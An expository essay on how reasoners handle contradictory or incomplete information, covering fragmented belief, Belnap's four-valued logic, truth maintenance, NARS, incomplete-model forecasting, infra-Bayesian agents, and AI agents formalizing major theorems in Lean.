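- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

"Roughly" means to within 20 degrees, so the three can't all be true. Lewis believed each of them but never their conjunction, and he didn't believe everything. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the first and third statements, and another the second and third. Each was consistent, so he could use all of classical logic within it. When he put the fragments together, he decided instead that both the street and the railway run roughly northeast–southwest.

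On this account, someone believes a statement if at least one fragment entails it. Explosion can't occur because no fragment contains a contradiction. Inferences from one premise are always safe, but an inference from several premises is reliable only if a single fragment contains them all, so even the step from "A" and "B" to "A and B" can fail.

The restriction also blocks harmless combinations. Someone may know from the timetable that a train arrives at half past five, and from shopping trips that the bakery shuts at five. If these facts are in different fragments, the person may still plan to buy bread after arriving. A stricter rule would accept only what every fragment entails, much as a sceptical reasoner treats conflicting defaults. Under that rule, Lewis would not have believed that Nassau Street runs east–west, although he would have said so if asked.

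In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) defends fragmentation as a way to describe people who can use a piece of information for some purposes but not for others. Egan also lists open problems, including how to construct such models and how to judge whether a fragmented believer is rational. The first problem is serious because if the only evidence for separate fragments is that someone failed to combine two beliefs, the fragments don't explain the failure. The idea works better for computers, because a designer who divides a knowledge base into partitions, as in access-limited logic, can tell in advance which conclusions the program will miss.

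The failure may also lie in the reasoning rather than the storage. *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents* (Gutsche, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who pays €10 a month for a 50% discount, spends only €100 a year after the discount, and believes that the subscription saves money. The shopper has never worked out that it costs €120 a year and saves only €100.

Gutsche represents an agent by a set of stored beliefs and a function that returns everything the agent can infer from them. The function must satisfy three conditions:

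- Its output includes everything in its input.
- Applying it a second time adds nothing.
- Adding beliefs to the input never removes anything from the output.

Such reasoning need not find every consequence, or even be sound. In one example, Alice finds a restaurant cheap and believes that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She also believes that Bob finds cheap whatever she finds cheap, and that whatever Bob finds cheap is expensive by her standards. These beliefs are inconsistent. But if she considers only how each of them would classify the restaurant, she concludes that it is not expensive for her and that it is cheap for Bob. She does not go on to infer from Bob's opinion that it is expensive for her.

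The standard possible-worlds theory is the special case in which every agent draws all consequences. The new semantics is much more general, but it allows so many functions that we can't use it to predict anything about Alice until someone specifies her function. Gutsche also cites experiments in which agents classified objects together and corrected their beliefs whenever communication failed. If each agent eventually used all its beliefs about the other's categories, the agents always ended up consistent, so a contradiction can disappear without anyone noticing it. Gutsche leaves open when this happens in general.

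Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), argues that such cases involve a lack of access to information, not a lack of information. A weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone could explain the danger step by step without telling the player a single new fact. Schwarz's other example is the rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. For a number with digits a and b,

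10a + b = 9a + (a + b),

and 9a is always divisible by 3. When Schwarz explained this to a ten-year-old daughter, she already knew each step but had not put them together.

Schwarz finds fragments more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude, because people can often combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight. Overlapping fragments could reproduce this pattern. But with eight facts, allowing every combination of three and no combination of four would take 56 fragments. The model would then be little more than a list of what the person can do. Schwarz would prefer a theory of how people retrieve information and convert it into a usable form, but doubts that a simple one exists.

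### The values "both" and "neither"

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions from a database with conflicts and gaps. *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026) describes the logic's four values as states of information. The computer records separately whether it has information for each basic statement and whether it has information against that statement.

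| Information for? | Information against? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| yes | yes | both |
| no | no | neither |

There is information for "A and B" if there is information for both parts, and against it if there is information against either part. There is information for "A or B" if there is information for either part, and against it if there is information against both parts. These rules give the following tables.

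| A and B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | both | neither | false |
| A both | both | both | false | false |
| A neither | neither | false | neither | false |
| A false | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true | true | true | true | true |
| A both | true | both | true | both |
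| A neither | true | true | neither | neither |
| A false | true | both | neither | false |

"Not" exchanges true and false and leaves "both" and "neither" unchanged. The oddest result is that the conjunction of a "both" statement and a "neither" statement is false, because there is information against the first statement and none for the second.

An inference is valid in this logic if there is information for the conclusion whenever there is information for every premise. For example, "Ann is not at the museum or the concert" still entails "Ann is not at the concert":

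1. Information for the premise is information against "museum or concert".
2. By the rule for "or", there is then information against each part.
3. Information against "concert" is information for "not at the concert".

The derivation about the moon fails. "Ann is at the museum" has the value *both*, and "Ann is on the moon" has the value *false*. The tables therefore assign *both* to "museum or moon" and to "not at the museum", so the computer has information supporting each premise but none supporting the conclusion. It can accept lines 1 and 2 but not line 3.

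The logic has to give up the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, even where there is no conflict. The premises "Ann is at the museum or the concert" and "Ann is not at the museum" then imply only that she is at the concert or the information about the museum is contradictory. A reasoner with separate evidence that this information is consistent can still conclude that she is at the concert.

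Other common inferences fail too. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) points out that modus ponens is invalid if "if A then B" means "not A or B". This is a serious limitation, since most knowledge bases consist largely of "if" rules. The computer also can't solve the puzzle of the three blocks, because the solution depends on the middle block being either green or not green, and "A or not A" can have the value neither.

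Lewis also objected that the tables misdescribe conflicting beliefs. They would give the conjunction of his three beliefs about Nassau Street the value "both", which counts as accepting it, although he never believed it. A reasoner that uses fragments can still take the step to B within each fragment but can't combine statements from different ones, while a reasoner that uses four values can combine any statements but can't take the step to B. Fragments therefore seem better when the reasoner knows which statements belong together, and four values seem better when it no longer knows where they came from.

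Lewis suggested that giving up the step could also help in reasoning with ambiguous words. Suppose Fred went to his financial bank but not to the river bank. Someone might accept "Fred went to the bank or the cinema" on the first meaning of "bank" and "Fred did not go to the bank" on the second, then wrongly conclude that he went to the cinema.

### A language model inside the logic

Language models contain a lot of knowledge but produce contradictory answers. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to assign truth values to basic statements. Whenever the reasoner needs a value, it queries the model twice, once to verify the statement and once to refute it. The statement is assigned true if the model can only verify it, false if it can only refute it, both if it can do both, and neither if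 it can do neither. The model could neither verify nor refute "America was discovered in 1492", because the date depends on whose discovery counts.

The logic has nine values because each of the two requests can also fail to produce a usable reply. No request failed this way in the experiments, and the remaining four values combine as in Belnap's tables. The reasoner stores the model's first verdict on each statement and never changes it. The verdicts then form an ordinary assignment of values, so the existing proofs that the logic's rules are sound and complete still apply. These proofs guarantee that conclusions follow from the premises, but they don't show that the model's verdicts are correct.

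The researchers tested the verdicts on 400 answers to graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 400 answers to short factual questions (SimpleQA), half of them correct. They compared the double request with simply asking whether an answer was true. They scored both methods using macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Questions | Models | Share given a definite verdict | Score, double request | Score, single request |
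|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | larger | 59% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GPQA | smaller | 50% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| SimpleQA | larger | 58% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| SimpleQA | smaller | 50% | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The double request scored higher, but it was scored only on the answers it judged, while the single request had to judge them all. A fairer test would let the single request skip its least certain answers too. The double request also took more than two and a half times as long.

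About 30% of the verdicts were "both", and between 11% and 20% were "neither". Some of the contradictions may come from the prompts, because one version told the model not to look for faults when verifying and to build a case against the answer when refuting. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far less capable than current ones, so these percentages are weak evidence about newer models.

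In an extended version of the paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a complete reasoner and tested it on medicines. They gave it 200 facts and 28 rules, some deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". It derived 712 further statements, including that Valium is not addictive, and asked GPT-4o about each. The model's answers contradicted the knowledge base 92 times, and 25 of these contradictions concerned claims that particular opioids are not addictive. The reasoner kept the correct conclusion that Valium is a sedative, whereas classical logic would have allowed it to derive any statement from the contradictions. The run took 760 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the model's replies.

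This shows that the method can locate contradictions without letting them spread. It is weaker evidence that the method finds errors in real medical databases, because the researchers planted false rules about well-known drugs. If the model labels a false statement true, no contradiction appears and the error remains.

### Recording what each conclusion depends on

Marking a conflict about Valium doesn't settle which side is right. Allen and colleagues leave that question to future work and mention truth maintenance as one possibility. A truth maintenance system records which assumptions support each conclusion. When the reasoner withdraws an assumption, the system also withdraws the conclusions that have no other support.

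Take the two conflicting messages about Grandmother's bus: the central station at six, or the airport at seven on a different bus.

| Conclusion | Support |
|---|---|
| She arrives at the central station | first message |
| She arrives at seven | second message |
| She arrives before eight | either message alone |
| She arrives at the central station at seven | both messages together |

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption Based TMS* describes a system that stores every inference and avoids contradictions it has already found. Once it records that the two messages conflict, it rejects the last conclusion because that conclusion depends on both messages. It keeps the conclusion that she arrives before eight, whichever message turns out to be wrong.

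Other systems work with one set of beliefs at a time and label each statement IN or OUT. *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* sets out what happens when a new justification arrives:

1. The system adds the justification and lists the statements it could affect.
2. It looks for a valid justification for each of them that doesn't run in a circle. Two rumours that support only each other, for example, both count as unsupported.
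3. It labels a statement IN if it finds such a justification and OUT if it doesn't.
4. If a contradiction is IN, it traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and changes one of them.

Tracing a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it saves work. If a program has made 20 assumptions and the contradiction depends on two, the program only needs to reconsider those two.

Truth maintenance keeps every classical rule. From "museum or concert" and "not the museum", the reasoner can still infer that Ann is at the concert. It loses only the conclusions that depend on a withdrawn assumption, but if it withdraws the wrong assumption, some of those conclusions may be true. The records can't prevent this because they don't show which source to trust.

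Keeping track of alternatives can also take a lot of memory, because 30 assumptions have more than a billion possible combinations. The system can respond only to contradictions the reasoner has derived, so it would leave "the subscription saves money" labelled IN until the reasoner multiplied €10 by twelve.

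## General-purpose reasoners that assume incomplete knowledge

Most of the methods so far weaken an ideal reasoner to cope with gaps in knowledge, deadlines or contradictions. Two research programmes instead assume incomplete knowledge from the start. One replaces proof with a running record of evidence, and the other allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

### Truth as a record of evidence

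The computer scientist Pei Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on the view that intelligence is the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Experience-Grounded Semantics* (Wang, 2004) breaks this insufficiency into three conditions. The system is finite, so its processing capacity never grows to fit the problem. It works in real time, so every task has a time limit and new tasks can arrive at any moment. It is also open, so new information may contradict the old, and the answer to a question may not follow from anything the system knows. "Non-axiomatic" means that the system treats every statement about the world as open to revision.

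The simplest statements have the form "S is a kind of P", such as "birds are swimmers". Each kind of bird that swims is evidence for this statement, and each kind that doesn't is evidence against it. General categories count too: one that includes swimmers is evidence for the statement if it also includes birds, and against it if it doesn't. Let w⁺ be the amount of favourable evidence and w the total. The truth value is a pair of numbers:

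- frequency, f = w⁺/w
- confidence, c = w/(w + k), where k is a constant, usually 1

With k = 1, nine units of evidence give a confidence of 0.9, the default confidence for new information. The higher the confidence, the less the next k units of evidence can change the frequency, f. If all nine units are favourable, f is 1, and one unfavourable unit would lower it to 0.9. After 99 favourable units, one unfavourable unit would lower f only to 0.99.

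Unlike the closed-world assumption, NARS distinguishes "unknown" from "false". It assigns a confidence of 0 to a statement with no evidence, and a frequency of 0 with a confidence above 0 to a statement that all the evidence opposes.

The two numbers also help in choosing between answers. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of lecture notes, compares an answer that has been right 19 times out of 20 with one that has been right n times out of n. How large must n be before the second is preferable? Brady (2026), in *DriftScript*, gives the formula that one current version of NARS uses when it decides whether to act:

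expectation = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

With k = 1, an answer with six successes out of six ties with one that has 19 out of 20, and seven out of seven beats it. With k = 10, it takes 16 out of 16. The choice of k sets how cautiously the system treats a short record, and the logic doesn't determine which value is right.

### Deduction, induction and revision

Wang's *NARS* gives a formula for each inference rule. In the table, the first premise has the truth value (f₁, c₁) and the second (f₂, c₂).

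| Rule | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | M is P | S is M | S is P | f = f₁f₂, c = f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
| Induction | M is P | M is S | S is P | w⁺ = f₁f₂c₁c₂, w = f₂c₁c₂ |
| Abduction | P is M | S is M | S is P | w⁺ = f₁f₂c₁c₂, w = f₁c₁c₂ |
| Revision | S is P | S is P | S is P | w⁺ = w₁⁺ + w₂⁺, w = w₁ + w₂ |

Suppose the system has two premises, "robins are birds" and "birds are animals", each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. Deduction gives "robins are animals" a frequency of 1 × 1 = 1 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Confidence falls with each added premise, so a conclusion drawn from a chain of ten such premises has a confidence of only about 0.35.

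Induction is invalid in classical logic. From "swans swim" and "swans are birds", both (1, 0.9), the formula gives w = 0.81, so "birds swim" has a confidence of w/(w + 1) = 0.81/1.81, or 0.45. A single induction can't give a confidence above one half, because w can't exceed 1. Abduction works the same way, except that its premises share a predicate instead of a subject. If seabirds swim and gulls swim, gulls may be seabirds, again with a confidence of 0.45.

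Revision pools evidence from separate sources. Suppose gulls also swim but robins don't. Each species contributes 0.81 units of evidence about whether birds swim:

1. Swans and gulls together give w⁺ = w = 1.62, so "birds swim" has the value (1, 0.62).
2. Robins add 0.81 units against, so w rises to 2.43 while w⁺ stays at 1.62.
3. The revised frequency is 1.62/2.43 = 0.67, and the revised confidence is 2.43/3.43 = 0.71.

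The robins lowered the frequency but raised the confidence, because the system now has more evidence. Contradictory reports about Ann and the museum would likewise merge into one statement with a middling frequency. The basic rules combine only statements that share a term, so the system couldn't conclude from this conflict that she is on the moon. Temple University's *Basic Inference* notes that the logic tolerates inconsistency differently from existing paraconsistent logics.

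Pooling is legitimate only if the two bodies of evidence are distinct. Otherwise the system could derive the same conclusion twice from one observation and become more confident without new evidence. *PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguard. Each input has an identification number, each conclusion lists the numbers of the inputs it was derived from, and the system does not combine two statements whose lists overlap. These lists resemble the records of a truth maintenance system, but they have a maximum length, so a long derivation may lose some numbers and the system could then count evidence twice without detecting it.

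### Choosing what to process

A few hundred beliefs allow more combinations than a finite system can try. NARS groups its beliefs and open tasks by the terms they mention, and gives every item a priority based on its quality, past usefulness, and relevance to the current context. At each step it picks one task and one belief at random, favouring those with high priority, and applies the rules that fit the pair. Because each step is small, the system can report its best answer so far at any time.

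This approach is much more flexible than allowing a fixed number of splits, but less predictable. With a fixed split level, one can say which conclusions the reasoner will reach, whereas here the same knowledge can give different answers depending on how much time the system has and what else it is doing. Brady gives a small planning task in which an agent must pick up a key before it can unlock a door. The agent succeeds, but Brady warns that longer plans may fail, depending on the number of steps allowed, the priorities and the threshold for acting.

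*Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (Funakoshi, 2022) calls the NARS control algorithm "very naive", arguing that it struggles to avoid useless inferences and reach significant results in time. The paper suggests training the choice of steps by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Poor control seems the most serious practical weakness of NARS, because good formulas for truth values don't help if the system never picks the premises that matter.

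### What "sound" means in NARS

Wang rejects the classical standard of soundness for NARS because induction can't meet it and the system can never establish that its premises are true. An inference is justified in NARS if the conclusion's truth value reflects only the evidence that the premises supply. Validity therefore depends on the knowledge and resources available so far.

The obvious objection is that nothing then limits how wrong the system may be about the world. Suppose it contains the statements "birds fly", with a frequency of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.9, and "penguins are birds", with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. It deduces that penguins fly, with a frequency of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.77, although no penguin does. If it then observes nine penguins, none of which fly, revision lowers the frequency only to 0.26, because the inference from birds still counts as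 3.3 units of evidence. After 100 penguins, the frequency is 0.03. The error shrinks as evidence arrives, but the initial confidence of 0.77 didn't indicate its size. Temple University's *Measurements of Uncertainty* concedes that high confidence doesn't mean a statement is "closer to the reality", only that new evidence will change it less.

Wang replies that no open system could ever count a statement as true under the stricter standard, which requires that no future evidence could cast doubt on it. Truth still matters to the system in another sense, since it acts on the expectation that future experience will confirm its beliefs. Wang adds that human minds are in the same position.

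Certainty is unavailable, as the reply states, but error can still be limited. PAC-semantics gives an error rate on the single assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Temple University's notes reject the usual assumptions of statistics for a system with insufficient knowledge. That is defensible where conditions keep changing, but it gives up a useful guarantee where they are stable.

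### Recent work on NARS

A logic for agents also has to cover goals. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, found that the usual way of writing "avoid G", as a goal to bring about not-G, can lead an agent to cause the harm it wants to avoid. The agent in Xu's example wants to avoid being hurt and has two beliefs:

- Pressing a button when a light is on leads to being hurt, with a frequency of 0.7.
- Pressing the button in general leads to not being hurt, with a frequency of 0.9.

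It reasons backwards from the goal "not hurt" and finds that pressing the button usually leads to it. So it presses the button unnecessarily, and because 0.9 is greater than 0.7, it may press it even when the light is on.

Xu's solution is a separate kind of statement, the anti-goal, which passes from an event to its causes. If being hurt is an anti-goal and pressing a button causes it, pressing becomes an anti-goal too. The agent presses to prevent harm only if it has learned that harm follows when it doesn't press but not when it does. Xu tested this in four tiny worlds with a light, a button, and either food or pain. After 80 steps of random pressing, the agent correctly pressed or held back in all four. The tests confirm that the rules work as intended, but they involve a single button and a minimal program, not a full NARS.

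*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) introduces 1,000 reasoning problems in English, each translated into the formal language of NARS. The problems take one to nine steps to solve. In one, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and the question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. Nothing links the premises to innovativeness, so the correct label is "uncertain". ONA, a version of NARS, runs for 20 steps on each problem before it receives the question. An answer with a frequency of at least 0.5 counts as "true", one of at most 0.05 as "false", and anything else, including no answer, as "uncertain".

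The collection doesn't measure how well NARS reasons, because Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems on which ONA gave the expected label. The translation also changes some premises, turning "if A, then B or C" into the two rules "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", which claim more than the original. For example, a rule that Ann is at the museum or the concert on Saturdays would become two rules that put her at both. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge this and describe the translator as suited to a controlled set of problems, without claiming that it preserves meaning in general.

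Brady's example of learning is more encouraging. An agent twice observes the sequence "see food, grab, have food". When it next sees food and has the goal of having food, it grabs, although nobody gave it a rule. Learning this from two examples is impressive, though the agent's world contains only three events.

### Why Bayesian learning needs the true hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible series of observations. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened. The strongest guarantees for this method assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is on the list. Kosoy (2017) points out in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that this is often unrealistic, because a forecaster always needs more computation than any of its hypotheses,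 so the environment would have to be simpler than the learner.

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of 0s and 1s. Every bit in an even position copies the bit before it, but the odd bits follow no pattern the agent can express. The agent starts with two equally weighted hypotheses. The last row gives the probability of ten pairs in which five of the odd bits are 1 and five are 0.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
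|---|---|---|
| Odd bits | 1 with probability 99% | fair coin tosses |
| Even bits | copy the previous bit | fair coin tosses |
| Probability of the ten pairs | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

After only 20 bits, the agent considers B about 10,000 times as likely as A, so it gives the next even bit about a 50% chance of being a copy. A predicted every even bit correctly, but the agent considers A unlikely because A also had to predict the odd bits, and those predictions were wrong.

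Adding a third hypothesis, with fair odd bits and copied even bits, would solve this agent's problem. But a longer list may also contain hypotheses that do well on the odd bits and badly on the even ones, and an adversary can choose the odd bits to favour them. Even Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with short descriptions, can fail this way. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) recounts a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who used the method's own predictions to choose the odd bits so that its probability for the correct even bit is clearly below 1 infinitely often. They also proved that a rescaled version avoids this failure and learns every computable rule of this kind.

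### Betting against the forecaster

Kosoy's solution is to let a hypothesis be incomplete. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. For the copied bits, the set contains every distribution in which each even bit copies the one before, whatever the odd bits do. Another model might contain every distribution in which each of three possible readings always has a probability of at least 0.1. This model fits any process observed through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

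An incomplete model doesn't assign a single probability to the data, so the learner can't update the model's weight in the usual way. Kosoy uses bets instead, adapting the method behind logical inductors. Gamblers replace traders, and before each observation the forecaster announces a probability distribution over the whole future rather than prices for statements. It chooses this distribution so that the gamblers make no net profit as a group, which limits how much any one of them can make.

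Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, who bet only when the forecast lies outside the model's set. Because the set is convex, some bet is then profitable on average under every distribution in the set. Suppose the forecast keeps giving a 60% chance that the next even bit will be a copy. A gambler pays 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it is, and gains 40 pence every time. If this went on forever, the gambler's profit would grow without limit, so the forecast probability of a copy must approach 1. The gambler never bets on the odd bits, so wrong guesses about them do no harm.

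Kosoy's theorem covers any list of incomplete models that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, subject to a mild technical condition. Each model is a set of probability distributions. With probability 1, the distance between the forecast and each set that contains the true distribution tends to zero. This holds even if the environment chooses the unpredictable part in response to the forecasts. The theorem still assumes realizability, since at least one true partial description must be on the list, but "even bits are copies" is far easier to get right than a full account of the sequence.

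Like the theorems about logical inductors, this one sets no deadline. Kosoy also leaves the cost of computing the forecasts unanalysed.

### A limit on the total error

Kusum proved a stronger result for a version of Solomonoff induction that uses a reflective oracle, which allows the predictor to be one of its own hypotheses. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even when those programs consult the same oracle. It answers randomly in borderline cases where a definite answer would contradict itself.

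The proof uses a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The hybrid is on the predictor's list, and the predictor can do worse than any hypothesis on its list by at most a fixed amount. The predictor and the hybrid differ only on the even bits, so the predictor's total error there must be finite.

Kusum's theorem covers any rule that gives a computable range for the probability that the next bit is 1. Let dₜ be the distance between the forecast at step t and the permitted range. If the rule is true, then

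2 × E[d₁² + d₂² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where E means the expected value, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule, and C is a constant that depends on the predictor. If K + C were 100 bits, for instance, the forecast would miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, over an infinite future. The theorem doesn't say when those misses occur. No ordinary program can replace the oracle, although one can produce a series of guesses at its answers that eventually settle.

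### Acting on the worst case

An agent whose incomplete model is a set of probability distributions can't simply maximise its expected reward, because each distribution may give a different expectation. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop, the agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent still keeps a record of the reward they would have brought, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start.

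With a single ordinary hypothesis set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one. In the next test, it chose between two arms of a slot machine. It knew only that the first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm paid more for a long time, since an adversary might lower that arm's probability once the agent switched. The Bayesian agents that did worse had been certain of one extreme case from the start. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian who considered all permitted values equally likely would also have chosen the second arm.

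The agent also chose the best policy in a version of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, and both boxes when it was less accurate. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tested its decision rule rather than its ability to learn.

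The most informative test had two arms, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that did so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, pulling the better arm could also lose the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a prior probability for it. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for that world.

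| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with an accurate prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, it lost about 100 times as much as the Bayesian because it kept avoiding the better arm. The Bayesian that failed also had an extreme prior. The regret figures imply a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull, so even a Bayesian that gave risky worlds a 5% probability would have avoided the better arm once it had learned which arm that was. The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects against a severely mistaken prior, but not that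 it outperforms a Bayesian with a moderately cautious prior.

### Guarantees, costs and results compared

| Design | Guarantee | Cost | Demonstrated so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARS | truth values reflect the evidence used, with no limit on errors about the world | small steps, and it can stop at any time | working programs on small examples |
| Kosoy's forecaster | forecasts approach every true model on the list, with no deadline | not analysed | a theorem |
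| Kusum's predictor | limited total error for every true computable rule | needs an oracle that no program can compute | a theorem |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | the best worst case among its hypotheses | manageable for a few hypotheses | slot machines and Newcomb's problem |

On the copied bits, NARS and Kosoy's forecaster would behave more alike than their theories suggest. If NARS counted each pair as one unit of evidence, then after 20 pairs it would assign "each even bit copies the bit before it" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.95, whatever the values of the odd bits. Neither design has to explain the odd bits to learn the pattern in the even ones. NARS needs only a counter, while Kosoy's forecaster has to find a forecast that balances the bets of infinitely many gamblers.

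In return, Kosoy can prove that the forecasts will become accurate if the rule is true, whereas NARS has no such proof. If the rule held for 1,000 pairs and then stopped, both would be wrong at pair 1,001, and Kosoy's theorem would not apply because the model was false. For someone who needs a general reasoner now, NARS is the only one of the four that already handles facts, rules and goals together. Its confidence values are not error rates, though, so the user would have to measure error rates separately on cases like the ones the system will face.

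## Language models, proof checkers and missing premises

Language models cover far more subjects than NARS, but they too can reach false conclusions, with no known limit on how often. Allen and colleagues let a language model supply truth values inside their logic, so its mistakes could become premises. It is safer to let the model only suggest proofs and have a proof checker reject any with an invalid step.

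### Proposing and checking

Suppose the premises are that Ann is at the museum or the concert, and that she is not at the museum. A language model proposes two proofs. One concludes that she is at the concert, and the checker accepts it. The other concludes that she is at the café because she usually goes there on Saturdays, and the checker rejects it because her Saturday habit is not among the premises. Even if 999 of the model's 1,000 suggestions are invalid, they only waste time. Under the weakest-link rule, by contrast, a doubtful step lowers the argument's score but stays in the argument.

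This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker only has to compare each step with the earlier lines it uses. The combination is sound even if the model is unreliable, but how many theorems it proves depends on the model. A failed search doesn't show that a statement is false.

Soundness also requires that the checker has no bug that lets an invalid proof through, that the axioms are true, and that the formal statement of the theorem means what its readers think it means.

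Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's language model Claude took 11 days to write a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs with a built-in checker called the kernel. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the rest, which came to 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

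The agents made mistakes. On the last day, one found that it had approved a false lemma after wrongly cancelling a factor. On a twelve-hour clock, the same mistake would be to conclude that 2 equals 4 because 6 × 2 and 6 × 4 both bring the hand to 12. Another agent had objected to the lemma, but even without that objection, the kernel would have rejected any attempt to prove it.

During the run, the software checked each theorem separately, assuming the theorems it relied on. These checks alone couldn't rule out two theorems that supported only each other, like the two rumours a truth maintenance system has to reject. The team therefore built the whole proof as a single project, which would have failed if any theorem lacked a proof or if the result used anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool then confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the one in a reference file,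 and an independent checker called nanoda accepted every part of the proof. A full build takes nearly six hours on a 96-core machine.

### Mistakes in published proofs

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification theorem gives the complete list. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete version in Lean, which dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff.

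The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and dropped hypotheses, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

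Proof checkers are good at finding missing premises, such as dropped hypotheses. Suppose an author goes from xy = xz to y = z and forgets to state that x is not zero. A human reader may supply the condition without noticing, but the checker rejects the step because it is invalid without that condition.

### What the checker takes for granted

A proof checker can't verify that a theorem's wording matches what its author meant. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, though no proof of it should pass. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If the hypotheses contradict each other, for example, any conclusion follows from them in classical logic.

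The risk is small for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement takes only a few lines and uses standard definitions. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare some of the proof's intermediate results with the papers they came from. Some of the Lean versions covered only special cases or used different definitions, but none of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error. The differences also can't weaken the final theorem, because its statement doesn't mention the intermediate results.

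The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. The post treats the existence of a proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing and the list would be incomplete, so a proof of completeness is good evidence against that error. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a list that includes too much is easier to prove complete.

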